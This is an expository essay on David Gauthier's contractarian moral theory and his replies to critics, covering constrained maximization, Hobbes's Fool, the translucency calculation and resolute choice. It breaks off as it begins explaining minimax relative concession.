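# David Gauthier's Replies to His Critics in "Contractarianism and Rational Choice" (1991)

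## Gauthier's theory, the two collections of essays, and why he thought morality needs a contract

David Gauthier (1932–2023) was a Canadian philosopher who taught at Toronto and then at Pittsburgh. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends contractarianism, the view that moral constraints are justified because rational people would agree to them. Philosophers usually divide such theories into two families, one descended from Kant and the other from Thomas Hobbes. Kantians start from respect for persons and ask which principles each of us could justify to everyone else. Gauthier, a Hobbesian, starts from people who want to satisfy their own preferences and asks whether they would have reason to accept any limits on how they do it.

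Critics challenged nearly every part of the book, and Gauthier answered them at length, first in 1988 and then in two essays in a 1991 volume that Peter Vallentyne edited. He thought his project was unprecedented. John Rawls had described his theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, but later withdrew the description in a footnote. In *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, Gauthier (1988) took the withdrawal as a sign that Rawls now understood his own theory better, and claimed the abandoned idea for himself.

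### The theory in outline

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a rational agent on the standard account maximizes expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. A rational agent need not be selfish, since people can have preferences about other things, including the happiness of others. Each person's utility has its own scale, so a utility of 1 for you and a utility of 1 for me need not mean that we are equally pleased.

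An outcome is Pareto-optimal when nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Gauthier starts from the idea that people who each maximize their own utility can miss such outcomes. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell in the table below gives the first person's utility, then the second person's.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First person cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
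| **First person defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The first person does better by defecting whatever the second does, getting 1 instead of 2/3 if the second cooperates and 1/3 instead of 0 if the second defects. The same is true for the second person, so two maximizers get 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3 each. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing course alone. It is also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. The two outcomes in which one person exploits the other are Pareto-optimal, so Gauthier needs an account of fair terms as well as an argument for cooperating.

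The theory has three main parts. On compliance, Gauthier argues that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, someone disposed to cooperate on fair terms with people they expect to do the same, even when defecting would bring a greater benefit. His bargaining rule, minimax relative concession, selects the outcome that minimizes the largest proportional concession anyone makes. The Lockean proviso governs what people bring to the bargain. It forbids bettering one's own situation by making others worse off than they would be in one's absence, except to avoid a loss to oneself.

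Gauthier contrasted this with the perfectly competitive market, where each person's pursuit of gain already produces an optimal outcome. He called such a market a "morally free zone" because constraint would serve no purpose there. The economist James Buchanan objected that markets depend on secure rights, enforceable contracts and the prevention of fraud, so trade is itself an example of rational morality. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, concludes that the label must be dropped. That seems right, but dropping it does little damage to Gauthier's theory, since he had written in the book that the market rests on an "underlying, antecedent morality". He also conceded in 1988 that the choice of a market economy depends on information about how different economic arrangements turn out, not just on reasoning about rational choice.

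### The two collections

*Gauthier's New Social Contract* (1988), the spring issue of the journal *Social Philosophy and Policy*, has eight critical papers followed by Gauthier's reply. Gilbert Harman wrote on rationality in agreement, Kurt Baier on value and preference, James Fishkin and Russell Hardin on bargaining and justice, and Buchanan on Gauthier's project as a whole. Edward McClennen compared constrained maximization with his own theory of resolute choice. Christopher Morris examined the place of self-interest in the theory, and Laurence Thomas examined the place of feeling. The same papers came out as a book later that year.

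Vallentyne's *Contractarianism and Rational Choice* (1991) has seventeen chapters. The editor begins by explaining what he calls Gauthier's three projects: a contractarian foundation for morality, a theory of rational choice, and a defence of the claim that rationality requires people to keep their agreements. The first part, on moral theory, opens with Gauthier's "Why Contractarianism?", followed by papers by Jean Hampton, David Braybrooke, Vallentyne and Morris. The second part, on the proviso and the bargaining rule, has papers by Peter Danielson, Donald Hubin and Mark Lambeth, Jan Narveson, Hampton again, and Wulf Gaertner and Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert. The third part, on keeping agreements, has papers by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, David Copp, Holly Smith, Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman, and Danielson again. The book ends with Gauthier's "Rational Constraint: Some Last Words".

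Some of the chapters had been published before 1991. Kraus and Coleman's appeared in *Ethics* in 1987, and Hubin and Lambeth's in the Canadian journal *Dialogue* in 1988. Morris is the only one of the eight symposium critics who returns in the 1991 volume, and he contributes a different paper. So in his "last words" of 1991, Gauthier mostly answers people he did not answer in his 1988 reply.

Two further exchanges are easy to confuse with these. *Ethics* ran a symposium in 1987, with Braybrooke among the critics. In 1988 the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published reviews by Annette Baier, Danielson and Hampton, and Gauthier replied to them separately in *Moral Artifice* (Gauthier 1988). In her review, *Can We Agree on Morals?* (Hampton 1988), Hampton announces one of her forthcoming chapters in Vallentyne's book.

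### The foundational crisis

In "Why Contractarianism?", Gauthier explains why he thinks morality needs a contract. The essay opens: "Morality faces a foundational crisis. Contractarianism offers the only plausible resolution of this crisis" (quoted in Svejda 2010, *Irrelevance and Evaluation*). Stephen Darwall reprinted the essay in an anthology in 2003, and Andrej Tomše translated it into Slovenian as *Zakaj kontraktarizem?* (Gauthier 2008).

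Gauthier cites several philosophers as evidence of the crisis. Nietzsche foretold the collapse of morality. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that we have largely lost our grasp of it, and Bernard Williams thought that modern moral philosophy draws on resources badly suited to the modern world. J. L. Mackie denied that there are objective values. Harman thought that moral hypotheses do nothing to explain what we observe, so we have to take nihilism seriously. These complaints differ, but Gauthier traces them all to one mismatch. Moral language belongs with a picture of the world as purposefully ordered, in which objective values help to explain what people do. We have dropped that picture and now explain conduct by desires and beliefs.

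Gauthier uses a minimal definition of morality, in which moral considerations are, from the agent's standpoint, constraints on choice that hold independently of the agent's desires, aims and interests. Someone can agree that a constraint has a moral justification and still ask why moral justifications deserve any attention.

One way to dismiss the question is to deny that morality constrains at all, and to hold that the moral person simply chooses in the light of a true understanding of himself. Gauthier counts Plato and Hume as allies of this view, though he has reservations about Hume, who admits that where justice is concerned a man can often seem to lose by his integrity. Gauthier also suspects that Socrates beguiled Glaucon and Adeimantus, his challengers in the *Republic*, more than he convinced them. In any case, the morality we have inherited from Christianity and Kant does constrain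 us. It restrains partiality, favouritism and cruelty as well as self-interest, even when we have thought our desires through.

Others accept the constraint but say it comes from our sympathy for other people, which holds our other desires in check. Gauthier grants that sympathy can do this, but he denies that it shows what people should do when they do not care enough about others, which is when they need a reason to restrain themselves. He makes the same objection to Rawls, who looked for principles that match our considered judgments. Gauthier argues that such a match gives people with little interest in being just no reason to be just. John Harsanyi, whose utilitarian theory resembles Rawls's in structure, had himself admitted that rational argument can show only that people who want to serve our common human interests must obey moral commands.

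Gauthier responds most fully to the objection that we should not demand foundations for morality. The objector says that we already have a practice of moral judgment, which we criticize and revise from within, as scientists do with theirs. Without defending foundationalism, Gauthier replies that we already have another way of justifying choices that makes no use of moral considerations. In what he calls deliberative justification, an agent justifies an act by showing that it best fulfils their own considered preferences. Moral and deliberative justification apply to the same acts and can conflict. A person who offers a deliberative justification but refuses to offer a moral one will not be moved by hearing that their conduct is immoral.

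Gauthier argues that the deliberative kind is the deeper of the two because of what he thinks distinguishes human beings from other animals, the ability to represent their own beliefs and preferences to themselves. Suppose I believe that the Blue Jays will win the World Series, that the National League team will win it, and that the Blue Jays are not a National League team. Once I consider these beliefs together, I feel pressure to give one up. If the first two are preferences instead of beliefs, I still feel that pressure, so I need some way to order my preferences. Gauthier thinks maximization is the only candidate. Svejda quotes him as saying, "There is simply nothing else for practical rationality to be."

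This is the weakest step in the essay. The fact that two of my wishes cannot both come true falls far short of showing that I must maximize anything. Gauthier had written in a note to the 1988 reply that the case for maximization "needs to be argued, and not simply assumed", but he does not argue it in the 1991 essay. Instead, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that something unconnected with the agent's own concerns could count in practical justification.

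The symposium critics had questioned Gauthier's account of preferences. Kurt Baier objected that careful reflection on false beliefs can still produce irrational preferences, and Fishkin raised the case of indoctrinated people. Gauthier answered that rational people subject their preferences to criticism, and that preferences produced by brainwashing are not autonomous and so do not count as considered. Uzan-Milofsky is unpersuaded because language, upbringing and politics shape everyone's preferences to a degree nobody can fully trace. Her worry is fair, though it also counts against most other theories that give weight to what people want.

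### Three ways out

Gauthier compares morality's position with that of religion. Religion called for the worship of a being who orders the universe to a purpose. Physicists and then evolutionary biologists learned to explain apparent order without purposes. This didn't refute religion, but it made religion unnecessary as an explanation. Deliberative justification threatens morality in the same way, because it leaves moral claims no role in justifying what we do, even though it doesn't prove them false.

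Gauthier quickly dismisses the idea that we need moral facts to explain behaviour, which might have let morality escape the challenge. To explain why a believer worships, we need to suppose only that she believes in God, not that God exists. Likewise, to explain why someone does his duty, we need to suppose only that he believes he has one.

A second escape, which Gauthier associates with Kant, is to argue that deliberative justification is incomplete and that completing it makes room for morality. Gauthier replies that deliberative justification seems to work well enough as it is, and that insisting it must accommodate morality assumes the point in dispute. An objective order of purposes could give agents reasons that do not depend on what they care about, but he thinks the sciences removed the case for such an order along with the case for religion.

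Gauthier takes the remaining route, which is to accept deliberative justification and find a place for morality within it. He admits that this looks hopeless, since a maximizer seems to have no reason to accept a constraint on maximizing, let alone one that holds whatever his preferences happen to be. His answer depends on the structure of the payoffs. When each person's best reply to the others leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, each gains more from the others' restraint than he loses by his own. Everyone then has reason to accept a practice under which all hold back, even though nobody has reason to do so unilaterally. Gauthier's example is mutual aid. If people helped only when it benefited them or when they happened to care, much help that is easy to give and valuable to receive would never be given. Each would therefore agree to help whenever the burden is small and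 the benefit large, provided that others do so too.

The argument depends on how people's pursuits interfere with one another, not on what they are pursuing. In that sense the constraint is independent of anyone's particular desires, as the minimal definition required. Two large problems remain. Gauthier must answer Hobbes's Fool, who grants that it is rational to make agreements but denies that it is always rational to keep them. He must also show why the test is what people would agree to in a situation prior to morality, given that they already live under practices that work tolerably well.

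Svejda objects to this whole line of thought by appealing to blame. Drawing on Russ Shafer-Landau, he argues that it is confused and unfair to condemn a woman for stealing from her grandmother while conceding that she had no reason not to. If we do condemn her, then wrongness must itself be a reason, and morality needs no further justification. But someone who doubts that moral justification has any authority will also doubt the authority of blame, so the argument assumes much of what Gauthier put in question. It also overlooks Gauthier's conclusion that once morality has its place within deliberation, moral considerations are reasons like any others. Svejda can fairly object that Gauthier makes their force depend on the success of the contract argument, and that most of us are more certain that theft is wrong than that any such argument succeeds.

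### Is the result still morality?

In Gauthier's theory, people agree to restrain themselves because cooperation benefits them. Critics objected that this leaves out people who have nothing to offer. Annette Baier complained that Gauthier's morality "simply drops a very large section of what has traditionally passed as morality", including any commitment to care for the handicapped and the dependent elderly. Braybrooke extended the point to nations, arguing that a rich country would have no reason to deal with a poor one if it stood to gain nothing. He doubted that reason alone could supply everything we want from morality. Hampton traced the fault to Gauthier's theory of value. In her view, we owe respect to an infant or an old man past his prime because human beings have an objective worth that does not depend on their usefulness to anyone.

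Gauthier had acknowledged in the book that his theory covers only those who can take part in mutually beneficial cooperation. In *Moral Artifice* he did not deny this exclusion, but turned to what his reviewers had conceded. Hampton granted that anyone who believes in objective human worth must justify that belief and explain what reason people have to respect that worth. Baier granted that a morality built on kinship and affection exposes people to exploitation, and that nobody had yet solved this problem. These concessions show that the rival views also have unsolved problems, but they do not answer the objection that his contract leaves people out.

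His more general reply was that the theory does not have to fit our moral intuitions. The aim of *Morals by Agreement*, according to a sentence Lehning quotes in *An analysis of Gauthier's Reasoning about Morals*, was to validate morality as a set of rational and impartial constraints, "not to defend any particular moral code". Gauthier takes the same position in passing in his 1988 reply. In a note on whether a decent person must refuse to cooperate with a villain, he says what he might stress *if* he were concerned to reconcile the theory with our intuitions. Uzan-Milofsky points out that if nobody may check the theory against moral judgments, it has to rest entirely on its premises, so every premise needs either a proof or general acceptance.

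By 1991 Gauthier had softened his position a little. He still did not try to meet Rawls's test of fit with considered judgments, but he accepted that calling these constraints "morality" would be misleading if they had nothing in common with what people ordinarily mean by the word. He says the common feature is impartiality, because terms that equally rational people would all accept favour none of them. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the contract merely codifies selfishness, but a poor one to Baier, Braybrooke and Hampton, since terms can be impartial among the contributors and still ignore everybody else.

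### Mutual unconcern

In the book Gauthier also assumed that the bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. One reason was that people care about only a small circle of others, while most cooperation is with strangers. Another was that people can exploit those who care about them. He also liked the idea of a society that imposes no emotional ties on its members, and he cited Kant's insistence that morality must not depend on feelings that people may lack.

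Vallentyne and Morris both thought the appeal to Kant out of place in a theory that treats reason as an instrument for satisfying preferences. Vallentyne added that real people's attachments affect how they bargain, so a contract among people unconcerned with one another need not be one that real people would make. Morris's more fundamental objection was that the assumption of mutual unconcern is not a harmless simplification, because what it removes (love and care, but also envy and spite) is itself morally relevant. He also argued that Gauthier could not defend self-regarding preferences as the proper ones from which to judge our practices, since Gauthier held that all value is subjective and nothing in his account ranks one kind of preference above another.

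In his 1988 reply, Gauthier partly conceded the point, saying that he needed only to show that morality is compatible with people having no concern for each other, not to suppose that they in fact have none. He now applied the assumption only to the choice of institutions, which people should base on preferences that leave out their concern for one another. Once the institutions exist, people may act on their affections within them. Uzan-Milofsky objects with a case from her student days, when a heartbroken friend knocked on her door the night before an exam. On reflection, she let the friend in, at some risk to her grade, and she thinks the revised account cannot accommodate such a preference. Her objection is overstated, since Gauthier permits people to act on affection within existing institutions. But he also tells people to set aside preferences that may be among their firmest when they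 choose those institutions, and Morris's question about priority remains unanswered for that choice.

In "Some Last Words" Gauthier changed his definition of morality. The book had defined it as a constraint on the pursuit of individual interest, which he now called misleading. He explained that morality as he understood it rationally limits "the pursuit of one's aims and objectives" (p. 323), including aims that have nothing to do with one's own well-being. Uzan-Milofsky takes this as dropping the assumption of mutual unconcern, and it is hard to read it otherwise. The change fits the argument of "Why Contractarianism?", which never depended on people being selfish. Two campaigners for different good causes who compete for the same donors can face exactly the payoffs in the table.

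It also partly brings back the people who were excluded, because contributors who care about a disabled child will bring that concern to the bargain. But the child's claim then depends on somebody else's affection, which is close to the reliance on sympathy that Gauthier had rejected in Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* also reports Susan Dimock's 1999 objection that if concern for others counts in the bargain, people raised to put others first, particularly women, will bargain badly.

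### How far the theory revises morality

Adam Morton (1993), reviewing *Contractarianism and Rational Choice*, found Gauthier more explicit in the opening essay than ever before that he was offering a revision of morality, or a substitute for it. This perhaps gives too little weight to impartiality, which Gauthier offers in that essay as the reason for not calling the result a mere substitute. Still, Morton saw that if the description is even roughly correct, Gauthier is a peculiar sort of realist. He holds that there are right and wrong answers about morality as he reconstructs it, while our culture's intuitions may provide no such answers. Morton likened this to a mild form of eliminative materialism, the view in the philosophy of mind that some everyday mental concepts pick out nothing real. He added that none of the contributors had fully considered this, and that he could not tell which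 of their objections Gauthier was entitled to dismiss.

Morton's own question was how many rational substitutes for morality there are. Someone might decide to live by whatever contract rational, self-interested people would make, but there may be more than one such contract. Gauthier argued for a single answer on the grounds that rational people are constrained maximizers, and that constrained maximizers would settle on one kind of contract. Morton thought the papers by Copp, Danielson and Smith had badly weakened that argument, since what is rational for one person may depend on what sort of people surround her. The status of those outside the contract also seemed open, since Morris had described several ways of treating them within the same general scheme. Morton concluded that if the details can go several ways, either some moral consideration that does not come from rational self-interest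 has to settle them, or it is wrong to reconstruct morality as a single set of constraints on rational agents.

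## Whether it is rational to keep the agreement

Hobbes's Fool, who would break an agreement whenever he could gain more by doing so, has a strong case in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gauthier accepts that defection, as a single act, brings the greater gain. His argument in *Morals by Agreement* is about what kind of agent it is best to be. He compares constrained maximizers with straightforward maximizers, who always choose the act with the highest expected utility at the time. He argues that constrained maximizers do better overall, and that their cooperative acts are therefore rational.

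### Does constraint pay?

Suppose people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With the payoffs used earlier, a straightforward maximizer gets 1/3 from meeting anyone, because no constrained maximizer will cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 when she meets another of her kind and 1/3 otherwise. She therefore does better than a straightforward maximizer if there are any others like her, and equally well if there are none.

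Real people can hide their dispositions, so Gauthier repeats the argument for translucent people, whose dispositions others detect better than by chance but not with certainty. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for a cooperator while he recognizes her disposition and exploits her. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

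Everyone starts from 1/3, the payoff from mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 each time she and one of her kind recognize each other, and loses her 1/3 each time a straightforward maximizer exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 each time he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore:

- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2rq/3

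The first is larger than the second when rp > (1 + r)q, or, dividing both sides by rq, when

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, then p/q is 4, so constraint is rational only if 1/r is less than 3, meaning that more than a third of the population is already constrained. If half are, a constrained maximizer's expected utility is about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer's is 0.40. If only a quarter are, the figures are 0.35 and about 0.37, so straightforward maximization is better, as the Fool claims.

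This is a serious limitation, because in a population made up mostly of Fools, each does best by this calculation to stay a Fool, so it cannot explain how constraint would get started. The calculation also treats r as fixed, although everyone else is supposed to be choosing a disposition too. Danielson was one of several critics who made this objection. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, charges Gauthier with inconsistency for having people anticipate one another's reasoning when they choose acts but not when they choose dispositions. Gauthier had written in the book that the choice among dispositions was only a heuristic device for asking which disposition maximizes utility. Mintoff replies that the same question then arises about having a disposition, since how well it serves you depends on what others are disposed to do.

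### The Fool's two mistakes

In "Why Contractarianism?" Gauthier answers the Fool without algebra. The Fool's first mistake is to overlook that people can share practices such as promising only with those disposed to keep to them. If someone will keep a promise only when it suits them at the time, it is foolish to rely on them for more than that. Such people could exchange only promises they would have an interest in keeping anyway, and would miss any benefits that require more.

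Gauthier gives the example of two neighbouring farmers, Jones and Smith. Jones's crops will ripen shortly before Smith's, and each man would gain if they brought in both harvests together. But Jones is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet Smith or anyone else from the district. He would gladly promise to help with Smith's harvest in return for help with his own. Both men know, however, that once Jones's crops are in, he will gain nothing by helping, since he doesn't care about Smith or what the neighbours think. So Smith refuses, and each harvests alone. Jones would have done better if he had been able to make the promise and keep it.

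The Fool's second mistake follows from this. He fails to see that people who really are disposed to comply, even when it isn't in their interest at the time, can expect to do better than people who aren't. They sometimes lose something by complying, but others welcome them into arrangements that exclude the Fool.

Florida matters because it removes the ordinary reasons for keeping promises. Harman pointed out that people seldom come to trust each other in a single encounter, and that when they deal repeatedly, long-term self-interest can explain why they cooperate. Gauthier deliberately set repeated dealings aside. McClennen notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that both kinds of maximizer can be expected to return cooperation for cooperation in a repeated game. They differ in the last round, which is when Jones's promise falls due. Only the constrained maximizer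 still cooperates then, if she expects her partner to be constrained too.

The reply to the Fool also seems to prove too much. If being an acceptable partner is advantageous, so is observing whatever constraints the neighbours happen to expect, fair or not. Gauthier raises this objection himself, and remarks that his essay might then have been called "Why Constraint?" He answers that people who reflect on their practices will notice that other sets of constraints would also benefit everyone. Those who would gain from renegotiating will press for it, so only practices that people would agree to are stable. Yet he admits that it would be irrational to forgo the benefits of an existing moral order merely because a fully rational agreement would give one more. The victim of an unfair practice may thus have good reason to comply with it, even after she recognises that it is unfair.

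### From the disposition to the act

Suppose that it is advantageous to be disposed to keep agreements. Jones has this disposition, Smith has already helped him, and Jones is ready to leave for Florida. Is it rational for him to stay and help Smith? Gauthier thought that it is, and that this follows directly from the rationality of the disposition. He wrote of a perfectly rational agent, "If her dispositions to choose are rational, then surely her choices are also rational."

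Harman denied that this follows. He agreed that under ideal conditions it could be rational both to become a conditional cooperator and to act as one, but he saw no reason why a disposition worth acquiring must always be worth acting on. Holly Smith separated two assumptions in Gauthier's argument, both of which Uzan-Milofsky describes. The first, which Smith called the causal efficacy thesis, is that forming an intention to do something will cause one to do it. The second, the "rationality of perseverance" principle, is that if it was rational to form an intention, it remains rational to carry it out. Smith argued that Gauthier had not established the first and offered no positive argument for the second.

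A familiar example shows the difference. My car has broken down in the desert, and a passing driver will take me to town if I promise to pay her a large sum when we arrive. I may sincerely intend to pay and then change my mind once I am safe, which is a problem for the causal thesis. If I instead pay out of habit or embarrassment, my intention has had its effect, but this does not show that paying was rational.

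The philosopher Gregory Kavka pressed the point using the example of deterrent threats. A small country may have good reason to be disposed to resist any invasion by a much larger neighbour, because the disposition deters attack. If the neighbour invades anyway, resisting may only do the small country harm. Kavka thought that constrained maximization was likewise a rational disposition to act irrationally. Gauthier accepted the parallel but drew the opposite conclusion. He held that if it is rational to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails.

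Mintoff examines Gauthier's defences of this view and finds none adequate. Gauthier argued that calling an act irrational just means it should not be done, so someone who endorses the policy but condemns the act is hardly disagreeing with him. David Lewis replied that he did disagree, since he held that one ought to have the disposition but ought not to perform the act. Gauthier then said that he could not form an intention he knew would be irrational to carry out. But people can expose themselves to influences that will make them irrational later. Finally, Gauthier said that a fully rational person judges the largest stretches of her activity first and lets that judgment govern the smaller ones. Kavka saw some merit in this, but thought that a rational person also reconsiders a plan when much is at stake and the plan can no longer serve its purpose.

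Retaliation is an extreme case, but the difference between a threat that has failed and a promise that has worked only partly justifies rejecting retaliation while defending promise-keeping. Once Smith has brought in Jones's crops, Jones also has nothing more to gain from his disposition. Anyone who wants to separate the two cases has to explain why the promise's past success means that Jones should keep it now.

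Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, treats the same step as a move from one theory of rationality to another. People who accept that they should always maximize are likely to do worse, by that theory's own standard, than people who accept constrained maximization. Gauthier concludes that the maximizing theory must be revised. But a false belief can be beneficial, so showing that a theory is worth accepting does not show that it is correct.

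### Conditional cooperators and their rivals

Holly Smith and Danielson found a gap in Gauthier's argument even when people are transparent. Suppose that I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to, that you will cooperate if and only if you expect me to, and that each of us can see this about the other. We still might not cooperate, because mutual defection also fits both conditions.

Morton thought this was the most striking point the two of them made, and it seriously weakens the calculation. Gauthier's p has to be the chance that two constrained maximizers actually cooperate, and they can recognize each other without cooperating. If they recognize each other 80 percent of the time but fail to cooperate in half of those cases, p falls to 0.4. With q still at 0.2, the ratio of p to q is 2, and constraint is then never advantageous, however many constrained maximizers there are.

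The obvious repair is to have a constrained maximizer cooperate with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer. Holly Smith rejected a similar suggestion from Danielson as circular, since we need to know what a constrained maximizer is before we can identify one. Richmond Campbell proposed that a constrained maximizer cooperate with people who are ready to return cooperation when they move second, as Jones would have to. Mintoff answers with the case of someone who is trustworthy but untrusting. He would never cheat you if you went first, but when you must both act at once, he defects because he fears that you will defect. Campbell's constrained maximizer would cooperate with him in that case, knowing that he would not reciprocate.

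Mintoff's solution puts the circularity into a promise. I promise to lay down my arms if and only if you make this very promise. The self-reference is harmless, and if two people who keep their word both make the promise, both must disarm. This seems to me the neatest of the repairs, though it makes cooperation depend on communication as well as disposition. The farmers do not need such a promise, since Jones will already know whether Smith has helped him.

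Danielson also argued that Gauthier had compared too few strategies. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when that is needed to get the other person's cooperation. Two reciprocal cooperators do as well together as two constrained maximizers. Against an unconditional cooperator, a reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 1, while a constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2/3. So if people are transparent and the waiting problem is solved, reciprocal cooperation does at least as well as constraint against these types, and better when there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

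Gauthier could say that such victims will not last long, in which case the advantage disappears. But while they exist, his own test of which disposition maximizes utility favours exploiting them. This is a problem for anyone who wants the winning disposition to resemble morality, because that disposition protects people only to the extent that they are willing to withhold cooperation. Copp also questioned whether there are only two dispositions to choose between. Morton noted that under many conditions other strategies do better than constrained maximization, and that some of these can support a society but fit our ideas of decency even less well than Gauthier's does.

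Sayre-McCord objected that a straightforward maximizer may do better by pretending to be a constrained one, sending misleading signals to gain the benefits of trust without cooperating in return. Parfit (2001) agrees that anyone who could manage this would do better still, and reports Gauthier's answer that we are too translucent, since we would sometimes be unable to hide our real intentions while negotiating. But being found out only sometimes may not be enough to make deceit a worse strategy. If p stays at 0.8 and practice in deceit raises q from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of constrained maximizers needed rises from a third to three fifths. If q reaches 0.4, no share is enough. Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have reason to become better at spotting cheats, but cheats have just as much reason to become better at deceiving them. Rational choice theory cannot settle which side gains,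 because that depends on facts about human beings.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

McClennen sympathized with Gauthier's project but criticized its method. He thought that when people are only translucent, whether constraint is advantageous depends on too many uncertain quantities: how many deceivers there are, how often one meets them, how harmful each mistake is, and how good one is at deceiving. He preferred to treat the choice of a disposition as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. This approach fits well with the threshold in the calculation.

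His deeper criticism concerned time. Before the agreement, Jones wants to be the sort of man who will help. Afterwards, if he reasons about each choice as it comes, he will see that leaving is better. He can foresee this, and if he does, he cannot sincerely acquire the disposition to help. If he is also transparent, Smith will see that he has not acquired it.

McClennen's remedy was to treat the agent as a resolute chooser, who evaluates whole plans, adopts the best one, and lets it shape her preferences among the acts that later become available. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. A myopic Ulysses resolves to sail on and then gives in. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees that he will give in and has himself tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses decides to sail past and does so without being tied. McClennen argued that if people are willing to pay for ropes, police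 and surveillance to secure cooperation, they should be even more willing to secure it without that expense by sticking to their plans.

McClennen added that it may be misleading to call such a person constrained, because at the moment of choice she does what she then most prefers. She gives up only ranking outcomes separately from the plan that leads to them. McClennen suggested that some preferences that shift with context are useful and therefore rational, though most theorists regard such preferences as a sign of irrationality. A critic who rejected the step from a useful disposition to a rational act will probably also reject the step from a useful preference to a rational one. McClennen does provide an account of how one person could reason consistently from making a promise to keeping it, which Gauthier's choice among dispositions had lacked. Uzan-Milofsky disagrees, arguing that the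 sophisticated chooser's strategy is better in problems of assurance, where cooperation depends on whether people can trust each other to carry out a plan.

Gauthier conceded much of this in his 1988 reply, where he wrote that McClennen's account was "more systematically developed" than his own and had "wider applicability". He also admitted that he had ignored changes of preference in individual decision-making, and said he wanted to extend constrained maximization to cover them. At the end of "Why Contractarianism?" he says that morality requires a capacity to commit oneself, so that the self who agrees is also the self who complies. This goes beyond deliberative justification as he first presents it in the essay, which might require only that a person's preferences be in order at the moment of choice.

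### "Some Last Words" and the 1993 restatement

Morton reports that in his closing essay of 1991 Gauthier treats his disagreement with his critics about rationality as crucial, so that either he is wrong or they are. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier also distinguishes a rational person's formal aim, which is to realize her substantive aims as fully as possible, from the substantive aims themselves. Neither reports a specific reply to Holly Smith on perseverance, to Copp, to Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, or to the problem of mutual waiting, so on their evidence these objections cannot be counted as answered.

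In *Uniting Separate Persons* (1993), Gauthier redefined the constrained maximizer as someone who takes her reasons for acting partly from the utilities of possible outcomes and partly "from her plans and commitments". He still called constrained maximization the most fruitful idea in *Morals by Agreement*. The game theorist Ken Binmore had objected that rational players never choose an act that is worse for them whatever the others do, and that a commitment must be a move in the game, with some mechanism to enforce it. Gauthier said he was unmoved. Binmore's rule is a standard assumption of the theory Gauthier wanted to revise, so citing it against him does little to settle the dispute. But the new definition does not by itself show why a past commitment gives a reason to act when breaking it would better serve the agent's aims.

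### The later dispute

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh takes Gauthier to be justifying voluntary compliance from instrumental rationality alone, that is, from reasoning about how to satisfy one's preferences. According to Dean's *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (1997), MacIntosh grants that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, and that it was rational for Jones to become a constrained maximizer to get Smith's help. But he objects that once Jones has that help, it is rational, by the same reasoning, for him to become a straightforward maximizer again, and his new disposition then makes it rational to leave for Florida.

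Dean defends Gauthier by giving up inheritance. He separates the aim of rationality from the policy for pursuing it, and holds that an act is rational when it accords with the policy that best serves the aim. He allows that the best policy can change when the world changes, for instance if everyone became much harder to read. But he thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a certain situation becomes the wrong one merely because that situation has arisen. He adds that constrained maximization prescribes odd actions only when one person has misjudged another, whereas straightforward maximization leads even people who read each other perfectly to outcomes that are worse for all of them.

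This is a better argument than the one about dispositions, but it depends on the claim that standards of rationality apply to policies before acts, which MacIntosh need not grant. Dean must also answer a dilemma adapted from Parfit. If the maximizing theory is true, the constrained theory is false, and if the maximizing theory is false, its recommendation gives us no reason to accept constraint. Dean replies that the two theories agree about choices made in a fixed environment, and that choosing a policy can be such a choice. Mintoff had denied that Gauthier was entitled to assume this.

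Mintoff's own defence of agreement-keeping starts from common knowledge, which each person uses to work out what the others will choose. If a pill made anyone who took it visibly trustworthy, it seems obvious that two rational people in Hobbes's state of nature would take it and put down their weapons. Yet if they remain rational in the maximizing sense, each will still prefer to attack when the time comes. Mintoff concludes that the maximizing theory must be rejected. A defender of the theory can reply that the pill is worth taking because it makes people irrational at the right moment, which is what Kavka said about constrained maximization.

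In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, a later article in *Ethics*, MacIntosh describes Gauthier's position much as Dean does. On this account, the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance rationality's aim if we obeyed it. By that test, Jones should stay for the harvest, provided that people can judge his character well enough for his honesty to have won him Smith's help.

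## How the gains from cooperation are divided

A constrained maximizer cooperates only on fair terms, so Gauthier has to say which terms are fair. Most joint ventures allow many divisions that would leave everyone better off than no agreement, and people disagree about which is best. Gauthier wanted a rule that rational people would arrive at through bargaining alone, so that he could call the result fair without first assuming any moral principle.

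### Minimax relative concession

Each bargainer starts from what she would have without an agreement, which the Lockean proviso fixes. She then claims the most she could get without leaving anyone else worse off than they would be with no agreement. These claims usually conflict, so somebody has to concede. Gauthier measures each concession as a proportion:

relative concession = (best possible payoff − payoff received) / (best possible payoff − payoff without agreement)

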